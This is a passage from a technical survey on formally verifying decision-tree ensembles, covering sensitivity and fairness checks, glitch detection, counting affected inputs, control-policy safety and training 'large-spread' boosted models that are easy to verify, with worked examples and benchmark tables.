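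The weights must be whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf values by $\alpha$ and rounds them. It rounds up in the copy that needs a high score and down in the copy that needs a low one, so rounding can't hide a real pair. If the solver finds no pair, the model is insensitive at that margin. A pair it finds may fall short of the margin by up to $(m+1)/\alpha$, where $m$ is the number of trees. With the settings in the experiments this is at most 0.125, much less than 0.62, so the two inputs still have different classes.

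These are average times per feature, in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 57 | 198 |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 106 | 346 |
| MNIST, two digits | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 | timeout | timeout |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 | timeout | timeout |

SensPB also reached the limit for some HIGGS features. Ahmad and colleagues used Z3 for both SensPB and the SMT version, so the difference between those two columns comes from the encoding rather than the solver.

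The comparison with Veritas is less fair. Veritas has no query for a change of class, so Ahmad and colleagues used it to find the largest difference between the outputs of two inputs that differ in one feature. That difference is itself a sum of trees, with the leaf values of one copy negated, which suits Veritas's search. But the largest difference doesn't always involve a change of class. In the three-tree example, the largest difference for $x_2$ is 3.5. It occurs at $x_1 = 5$, where the score goes from −4.5 to −1 and the class stays the same, and also at $x_1 = 6$, where the class changes. Finding the exact maximum can also take much longer than finding one sufficiently bad pair.

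### Hard even for trees with one question

Ahmad and colleagues proved that sensitivity is NP-complete even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended the hardness result to trees of depth 1, which have only one split. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target.

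In a small example with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, each number has its own yes-or-no feature and a tree that returns the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". Another tree tests an extra feature and returns −10.5 for "yes" and −11.5 for "no". If only 3 and 8 are selected, the score is +0.5 or −0.5, so the extra feature decides the class. Any selection with a different sum misses 11 by at least 1, so the extra feature can't change the sign of the score. The model is therefore sensitive to the extra feature exactly when some selection adds up to 11.

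When each tree tests only one feature, local robustness is easy to verify if distance means the largest change to any feature. A verifier can pick the worst value for each feature separately and add up the results. Sensitivity is harder to verify because the verifier has to find values for the unchanged features that put the score close enough to zero for a change in the remaining feature to alter the prediction.

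The problem may be easier in practice than the proof implies, though. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because otherwise a program can keep a table of every reachable sum. The same method should work for one-question trees with leaf values rounded to a few decimal places.

### Counterexamples that could not happen

A sensitivity query searches the whole input space, most of which contains no real data. Varshney and colleagues show two images that differ in a few pixels and that a digit model classifies as 3 and 8, but both are meaningless blobs. In a second, more worrying pair, both images look like a 3, but changing 20 pixels makes the model classify one of them as an 8.

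The SViM tool looks for pairs of the second type in two ways. It can favor inputs whose individual feature values are common in the data, which affects only which counterexample it returns. Or it can exclude regions where the data are sparse, in which case a proof that no counterexample exists covers only the remaining regions.

SViM improves on the 2016 MILP encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues, which was slower than SensPB in its original form. Varshney and colleagues report that SViM is about ten times faster than earlier methods. They tested 36 models from 18 datasets, with up to 800 trees of depth 8. SViM also handles models with more than two classes.

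### Glitches

Monotonicity is too strict for many features, since a risk can properly rise and then fall as a feature increases. Chandra and colleagues look for something more specific, which they call a glitch: the output changes sharply and then changes back within a small range of one feature. Take three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in that feature, in increasing order. They form a glitch if the output at $x$ is either below both of the others or above both. Its magnitude is

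$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\;|f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+-x^-|}.$$

In the three-tree example with $x_2 = 9$, the score is +2 just below $x_1 = 4$, −1 at 5 and +2.5 at 6. The smaller of the two changes is 3 and the $x_1$ range is just over 2, so the magnitude is almost 1.5. With $x_2 = 3$, the scores at the same points are −0.5, −4.5 and −1, so the magnitude is larger, almost 1.75. The definition covers both glitches, but the MILP encoding would find only the one at $x_2 = 9$, because it requires the class to change and change back, and at $x_2 = 3$ the class stays negative.

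Finding a glitch is NP-complete even when the trees have depth 4. The tool Vikriti encodes three copies of the model in one MILP. It found glitches in all 15 models that Chandra and colleagues tested. Gurobi was far faster than Z3. On two models with 60 trees of depth 8, Gurobi took an average of 29 and 4.5 seconds per feature, while Z3 timed out on all 22 features of both. The search for the largest glitch didn't finish within 5,000 seconds on the two models with 1,000 trees, though their trees were only of depth 4 and 5.

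Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches indicate real faults more reliably than robustness violations do. For one model they found 258 robustness violations near test inputs. In 35 of these, nearby training labels differed, so a change of class was to be expected. But in 137, all the nearby training labels agreed, and the search for glitches in the same neighbourhoods found only 34. A developer who looked only for glitches would probably miss many other faults, even though each glitch may be more suspicious than a typical robustness violation.

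In the glitch that oncologists confirmed in their breast cancer model, the estimated probability of cancer falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71% as the measurement of cell shape increases from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539. However, the fixed values of the other features include a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius. A standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have these measurements. The model's behaviour is still odd, but Varshney and colleagues try to avoid this type of counterexample.

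### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

One counterexample shows that a model is unfair to somebody, but not whether it is unfair to one input in a million or to half of them. Counting the unfair cases is harder than finding one, because a search can stop at the first case while a count has to include them all. Programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution routinely handle millions of variables, far more than programs that count the solutions can handle.

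A tool can compare pairs of output-configuration boxes instead of pairs of inputs, which makes the problem finite. Suppose both features in the three-tree example range from 0 to 10, and $x_2$ is the protected feature. The boxes $x_1 < 4,\ x_2 < 8$ and $x_1 < 4,\ x_2 \ge 8$ have different classes and the same range of $x_1$, so every input in either box is a counterexample. Their areas are 32 and 8, and the two boxes with $x_1 \ge 6$ add another 32 and 8. Changing $x_2$ can therefore change the class for 80% of the input space.

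Zhao and colleagues do this with a tool called BoxQTE. An SMT solver finds pairs of boxes that contain counterexamples, and the tool computes the exact region that each pair contributes. If the other features may also change a little, BoxQTE first widens one of the boxes by the permitted amount. It gives upper and lower bounds throughout the run, because a box it hasn't examined could be entirely fair or entirely unfair. It starts with the largest boxes, which narrows the bounds sooner. On one model, the gap between the bounds after 250 seconds was 0.014, compared with 0.605 without this ordering.

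BoxQTE was compared with a method adapted from one for neural networks, which checks whether a region contains a counterexample and splits the region if it does. BoxQTE finished all 25 test problems within ten minutes each, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of the splitting method finished 5, 9 and 6, and none of them finished any of the 15 problems that allowed small changes to the other features.

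In a model of whether bank customers will take up a savings offer, changing only the age can change the prediction for about 8% of possible inputs. In a model of income, the figure is 0.4% for age and exactly zero for race and gender. BoxQTE established those zeros in less than 0.1 seconds, presumably because no tree tests either feature. These percentages treat every possible input as equally likely, so they aren't shares of real people. The models were small, with 50 trees of depth 3, because the number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the number of trees.

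*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* describes XCount, a tool that counts the cells between thresholds where a limited change to the chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount. It does not measure the cells' size. The three-tree example has eight cells, from four ranges of $x_1$ and two of $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ moves the score by more than 3 in the four cells with $x_1 \ge 5$. It also changes the class in four cells, but not the same four. Those four cells are half of the grid but 80% of the area, so a share of cells can be misleading.

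XCount represents the trees as decision diagrams. A decision diagram asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and identical branches share a single node, so a program can count all the inputs with a given result without listing them. The simplest method adds all the trees into one diagram, but the diagram quickly becomes too large. XCount does the following instead:

1. It fixes the chosen features at one pair of values and removes the branches that these values make unreachable.
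2. It subtracts the two versions of each tree from each other and then adds up the differences. Trees that don't test the chosen features cancel out. For $x_2$ in the three-tree example, only $T_3$ remains.
3. It repeats this for every permitted pair of values and combines the counts by random sampling, so that it doesn't count a cell twice.

The sampling makes the count approximate. In the experiments, XCount guaranteed an error of at most 10% with 90% probability, which is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the results were within 10% of it.

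The experiments covered 3,194 problems, on models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of them. The best general counting program solved 721, and using a single large diagram solved 153. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems for models with more than 400 thresholds, a size that is not large by the standards of local robustness. The experiments also let a feature cross only one threshold, so they measured the effect of a small step, not an arbitrary change.

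### Verifying a control policy

A model that controls a robot or a warehouse makes one decision after another, and each decision affects the next input, so a proof about single inputs doesn't show that the system never reaches a dangerous state. Jain and colleagues group the possible states according to a few conditions, such as whether the robot is next to a wall. For each action and each pair of groups, they use Veritas to check whether some state in the first group makes the model choose that action and leads to the second group. If the resulting graph has no path from a starting group to an unsafe one, the system is safe. A path in the graph may not be possible in the real system, in which case the program refines the groups and repeats the check.

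Veritas checks whether the sum for the chosen action can exceed the sums for all the others, but it can constrain the input only with an interval for each feature. The rules of a control problem often combine features, so Jain and colleagues express such rules as extra trees that impose a large penalty wherever a rule can't hold. In the three-tree example, suppose the rule is $x_1 + x_2 \le 12$. No input with $x_1 \ge 6$ and $x_2 \ge 8$ satisfies it, so an extra tree returns −10 in that box and 0 elsewhere. The model's highest score falls from 2.5 to 2, which the permitted input (3, 8) reaches. Some inputs in the other boxes may still break the rule, but one permitted input per box is enough because the score is the same throughout the box.

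This construction appears to have a flaw when there are several rules on continuous features. It checks each rule separately, so it imposes no penalty on a box where one input satisfies $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and another satisfies $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$, although no input satisfies both. This example seems to contradict a theorem stated by Jain and colleagues that rules out such errors. The error can only add connections to the map, so it may cause false alarms but can't make an unsafe system look safe. Their encoding for whole-number features lists every forbidden combination and doesn't have this problem.

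Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. The tree policies, which had 5 to 30 trees and were trained to imitate neural networks, usually performed about as well as the networks and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. Some proofs took seconds for the trees but timed out after 12 hours for the original network. General model-checking software beat the Veritas-based method on some problems.

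Verifying a copy of a model does not guarantee that the original is safe. In one case, a neural network that steered a small robot was unsafe, but the trees that imitated it were safe because they happened to turn the robot away at the last step instead of driving it into the wall.

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) addresses the same problem with a different search technique.

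### Could a neural network tool express these queries?

Few of these properties are specific to trees. Zhao and colleagues list several tools that verify individual fairness for neural networks. One uses Marabou to verify the version with a confidence level, and others measure how much of the input space is fair. The neural network method that Jain and colleagues adapted also used Marabou.

CAISAR's method of merging two networks into one would also work for sensitivity and monotonicity. The merged network would contain the same model twice, with the unchanged features connected to both copies. Checking for a glitch would need three copies. Counting can't be done in a single query because a verifier returns only yes or no, so a program has to call it repeatedly on smaller regions.

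However, the second copy probably adds more work for the solver in a neural network than in a boosted model. In a boosted model, any tree that doesn't test the changed features returns the same value in both copies, so the solver needs it only once. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer normally depends on every feature, so the two copies share almost nothing beyond the input.

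## Can boosted models be trained so that they are easy to verify?

Training can make local robustness easy to verify by limiting how the trees share features. Adding up each tree's worst-case output gives an inexact result only when no single allowed perturbation reaches all of the worst leaves. If training prevents this, the sum is exact, and a verifier can compute it in one pass over the model.

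### One question per tree

The strictest restriction limits each tree to a single split, making it a decision stump. Each stump tests only one feature, so a boosted sum of stumps is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to verify such models exactly, one feature at a time, when distance is measured as the largest change to any feature.

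$T_1$ and $T_2$ in the three-tree example are already stumps. Suppose we replace $T_3$ with a stump that returns +3 if $x_2 \ge 8$ and 0 otherwise. The score at (3, 3) is then −1. As a function of $x_1$, the sum of $T_1$ and $T_2$ is −1 below 4, −4 from 4 to 6 and −0.5 from 6 onwards. With changes of up to 3.5, the highest possible score is −0.5 + 0 = −0.5, so the score stays negative and the model is robust. Adding the trees' separate maxima would have given a bound of 2.5, which is too high to prove robustness.

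Most of the computation is sorting the thresholds, which takes on the order of $T \log T$ steps for $T$ stumps, or roughly 10,000 steps for 1,000 stumps.

However, boosted stumps can't express interactions between features, such as a rule that a large loan lowers the score only for applicants with a low income. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments on eight two-class datasets, ordinary boosted stumps made more errors than boosted trees of depth 4 on seven of them, by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On the eighth, which involved traffic signs, the stumps did better by 2.9 points.

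Stumps are easy to verify only for some kinds of distance. If the attacker has a limit on the sum of all changes, changing one feature leaves less for the others, so the features are no longer independent. In *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that verification is NP-complete under this limit and under Euclidean distance. If the limit is on how many features may change, verification is easy because the verifier can rank the features by how much damage each can do and take the worst ones.

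### Keeping thresholds apart

A less drastic restriction keeps deeper trees but separates their thresholds. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, introduced it for forests in which each tree votes for a class. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2025), extended it to boosted models. They define the spread of a model as the smallest gap between thresholds on the same feature in different trees:

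$$\psi = \min\{|v - v'| : v, v' \text{ are thresholds on one feature in two different trees}\}.$$

The model is "large-spread" for a distance $\varepsilon$ if $\psi > 2\varepsilon$. Thresholds within a single tree can be arbitrarily close together.

When distance means the largest change to any feature, the condition works because the permitted values of each feature form an interval of width $2\varepsilon$, which is too narrow to contain thresholds from two different trees. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box. The boxes for the worst reachable leaves of any two trees overlap within the permitted region, because for every feature at least one of the two boxes includes the whole interval. If every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share an input, so some permitted input reaches the worst leaf in every tree.

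In the three-tree example, $x_1$ has the thresholds 4, 5 and 6, each in a different tree. The smallest gap is 1, so the model is large-spread for distances below 0.5. Take the input (4.3, 7.8), which has a score of −3.5, and a distance of 0.4:

- $x_1$ ranges from 3.9 to 4.7, which includes only $T_1$'s threshold.
- $x_2$ ranges from 7.4 to 8.2, which includes only $T_3$'s.
- The highest reachable values are +1, −2 and +3, for a total of +2.

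The input (3.9, 8) does have this score, so the model isn't robust there. By contrast, the tree-by-tree sum failed at (3, 3) with a distance of 3.5 because all three thresholds on $x_1$ lie within the permitted range.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At (3, 3), for example, the tree-by-tree sum happens to be exact for every distance below 3. A large spread guarantees that the sum is exact for every input.

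This benefit comes from the model, not the search method, so other tools should benefit too. Silva starts by adding up the extreme leaf values, and on a large-spread model it could stop there. A neural network verifier would also get exact bounds if it treated each tree as a single operator, but probably not if the translation split each tree into separate leaf units.

### Attacks with a total budget

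The condition helps less when the attacker has a limit on the total change. In a voting forest every tree has one vote, so the attacker targets the trees that can be fooled with the smallest changes, and verification takes polynomial time. But boosted trees have different leaf values, so the attacker must weigh the size of each change against its effect on the model's output.

Suppose a large-spread model has a score of −3.5 and the changes may add up to a total of 6. Attacking tree A requires a change of 5 and raises the score by 3. Attacking trees B and C requires a change of 3 each and raises the score by 2 and 1.8. Attacking A gives the largest single gain, but it leaves the score at −0.5 and too little change to attack another tree. Attacking B and C together raises the score to +0.3. Finding the best set of attacks is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of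 items within a weight limit.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard in this case. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, as the hardness proof for sensitivity did. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11 again. Each number gets its own feature and a stump that adds the number to the score once the feature rises above it. If the total change is limited to 11 and the score has to reach 11, the attacker has to find numbers that add up to exactly 11. (The features start slightly above zero, which leaves room to cross the thresholds.)

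They also give an algorithm that is usually fast. It fills in a table with a row for each tree and a column for each whole-number budget up to the limit. Each entry records the largest gain available within that budget from the trees considered so far. For each new tree, the algorithm either skips it or picks one of its leaves. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the numerical value of the budget rather than its number of digits. A budget of 1,000,000 has three more digits than a budget of 1,000 but needs a thousand times as many columns.

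Real distances aren't whole numbers, so the program multiplies them by a power of ten, and each extra decimal place makes the table ten times as wide. It can save time by rounding the distances down and the budget up. This may cause false alarms but never missed attacks.

If the attacker can change a few features by any amount, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so the condition means that no two trees may test the same feature. Calzavara and colleagues state that verification is NP-hard here too, but this seems to be a mistake. Their proof represents a number $s$ by $s$ separate features, so the size of the model grows exponentially with the number of digits in $s$. Their table needs at most one column per feature, plus one for a budget of zero, so filling it in takes polynomial time.

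### Training a large-spread model

For the voting forests, Calzavara and colleagues first considered training an ordinary forest and keeping only trees that together meet the large-spread condition. Finding such a subset of a given size is NP-hard, and in their preliminary experiments any two trees broke the condition because the trees used the same thresholds on a few important features. Their program therefore also moves thresholds apart by random amounts until the condition holds. On a malware dataset, this reduced accuracy from 98% to 88% in the worst case.

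The boosted version enforces the condition during training. A modified LightGBM records each threshold it uses, and later trees can't split the same feature at a threshold too close to a recorded one. Each new tree can make up for the awkward splits of earlier ones, which is probably why boosting loses less accuracy. In a comparison on web spam with 101 trees per model, the voting forest reached 85% and the boosted model 97%. The experiments with boosted models didn't use the malware dataset.

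Training can run out of thresholds. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.015, at most 34 trees can test it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, a distance that Andriushchenko and Hein use for digits, at most two trees can test it. A dataset with ten such features would then allow at most 20 trees, even if each tree tested only one feature.

The main experiments avoid this problem because the datasets have 254 or 784 features and the distances are small. The table shows results for limits on the largest change. It gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind, but the times are for 500 inputs on models of equal size. CARVE-GBM verifies the large-spread boosted models.

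| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Silva, ordinary model | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.005 | 97% | 97% | 172 s | 12 s |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 1 s | 13 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 3 s | 3 s |
| Web spam | 0.0004 | 99% | 99% | 216 s | 5 s |
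| Web spam | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 2,142 s | 4 s |

Accuracy did not measurably fall here. With limits on the total change or on the number of changed features, it fell by at most 3 percentage points, with the largest loss on web spam. Calzavara and colleagues can't explain why Silva was so fast on the digits. They also didn't test Veritas, which might have narrowed the gap on the other two datasets.

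Predictability may matter more than average speed. With a limit of ten seconds per input, Silva could show only that the best ordinary web-spam model was robust on between 61% and 97% of the test set. For the large-spread model, the figure was exactly 96%.

Two further datasets, on Twitter spam, have 15 and 25 features and are closer to typical uses of boosted trees. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and CARVE-GBM checked 63,401 rows in at most 12 seconds per property. All rows passed, but some of the properties are weak. One of them, "stability", lets the score change by up to 8 when a single feature changes, which is enough to move a probability from 2% to 98%.

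### Limits of the approach

Someone has to choose the distance before training. The tree-by-tree sum is exact for that distance and any smaller one. For a larger distance it is only a safe bound, and an exact answer may require a general verifier or a new model.

This kind of training doesn't help verify models already in use, because retraining produces a different model. An existing model's spread is easy to compute, but it is zero if two trees share a threshold, as they often do. A verifier can still check the condition for one input at a time, using only the thresholds within the allowed distance of that input. For example, at (3, 3) with a distance of 1.5, the only reachable threshold is 4, so the tree-by-tree sum is guaranteed to be exact.

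The experiments cover only two-class problems, which the paper's reviewers listed as a concern. With more classes, a verifier compares the sums of two classes, so the thresholds would have to be far apart across both classes' trees, and training would run out of suitable thresholds sooner.

The restriction also does not make every property easy to verify. The subset-sum proof that sensitivity is NP-complete uses models in which each tree tests a different feature, so those models are large-spread for every distance.

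### Robust models can still be hard to verify

Training for robustness is instead meant to make more inputs robust, whether or not anyone can prove it quickly. This aim can conflict with easy verification, as it did in the forests that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained with added noise.

Gerlach and colleagues found no correlation between training time and verification time across eight training methods. Forests from two of the robust methods took about as long to verify as ordinary forests. Among the boosted models, those trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method took longest to verify, although the models also differed in size. Gerlach and colleagues write that "no method has been crafted for low verification time", but this overlooks the work on large-spread models.

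Those times are for an exact MILP solver, however, and Andriushchenko and Hein designed their method around a cheaper test. For trees deeper than stumps, their training algorithm minimises the error at the tree-by-tree worst case, so it favours models on which that simple bound works well. These are their results for trees of depth 4. "Robust error" is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong or that a permitted change can make it get wrong, and the last column is the estimate from the tree-by-tree sum:

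| Dataset | Training | Test error | Robust error | Tree-by-tree estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Ordinary | 22.7% | 55.2% | 61.7% |
| Diabetes | Robust | 27.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Cod-RNA | Ordinary | 3.4% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Cod-RNA | Robust | 6.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | Robust | 0.7% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

After robust training, the fast estimate is almost exact, though without the guarantee that a large spread gives. In the digit model, this may be because most pixels are either 0 or 1, and the robust model puts nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. A change of 0.3 can't move a pixel from 0 or 1 across those thresholds, so few branches are uncertain.

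This training is slow. On fraud data, Gerlach and colleagues measured 2,823 seconds for Andriushchenko and Hein's method and 2.2 seconds for ordinary boosting. The test errors in the table also rose, by up to 4.6 points. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining robust training with the large-spread condition, but haven't tested this.

### Related work since 2025

No later study seems to have extended large-spread boosted models to several classes or to global properties. The closest recent work concerns recourse, which is whether a person rejected by a model could get a better decision by making a feasible change. *CERBO* (2026) trains boosted trees so that a program can certify recourse in under a millisecond per person on a census dataset. Training took 1.3 times as long as with an earlier method at full size. The certifier also works on XGBoost and LightGBM models, at a median of 7.8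 milliseconds per person. These times are little evidence of how fast robustness proofs would be, because recourse requires only that some change works, while a robustness proof must rule out every harmful change.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to be easier to verify. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this "verifiability by design" and describes a 2019 training method that makes more ReLUs keep the same sign throughout the permitted region, which leaves an exact verifier with fewer cases to check. Other researchers train networks made entirely of logic gates, which suit solvers for logical formulas. Calzavara and colleagues argue that the earlier network methods offer only empirical speed-ups, while a large spread provably reduces the worst case to a single pass over the trees, at least when the limit applies to each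 feature separately.
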